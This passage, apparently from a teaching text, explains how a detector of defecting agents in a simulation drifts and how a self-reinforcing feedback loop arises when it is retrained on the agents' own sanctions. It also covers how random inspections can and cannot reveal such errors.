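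A new threshold can fix the drift in round 3. The detector flags more defectors and three times as many compliant agents as before, but its AUC stays at 0.97. This pattern occurs when all the agents become better at harvesting. The designer retrains the detector on the simulator's labels from round 3, and the error rates return to their original levels in round 4.

Round 5 shows a more serious kind of drift. The false-alarm rate is unchanged, but the detector misses most defectors, and AUC falls to 0.77. The defectors have found a strategy that looks more like compliance. Moving the threshold would reduce misses only by adding false alarms, so the detector needs labelled examples of the new strategy, and perhaps new features.

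Instead, the designer retrains the detector on the other agents' sanctions after rounds 5 and 6. AUC falls to 0.38, worse than chance, even though agreement with sanctions rises from 54% to 92%, which could be mistaken for a recovery. Agreement rises because the agents have started to sanction whomever the detector flags, and the detector learns from those sanctions. A designer can recognize this self-reinforcing label error when agreement with the training labels rises while accuracy on independent labels falls.

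Precision doesn't reveal the error either. It rises slightly in round 6, because three times as many agents are defecting. By round 7, the detector flags compliant agents more often than defectors, so the sanctions reward defection. The designer should stop training on sanctions, go back to the saved detector from round 4, and retrain it on independent labels from the later rounds.

Outside a simulator, the independent labels would have to come from random inspections. At a 2% base rate, inspecting 500 agents gives about 490 compliant agents and ten defectors. A designer could notice false alarms rising from 10% to 30%, since the number of compliant agents flagged would go from about 49 to 147, but ten defectors are too few to reveal a small fall in the detection rate. A detector that still catches 90% of defectors will miss at least three out of ten about 7% of the time, so a designer who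 finds three misses can't tell whether the rate has fallen to 75% or stayed at 90%. Pooling several rounds would improve the estimate only if the defectors' behaviour stayed much the same throughout.
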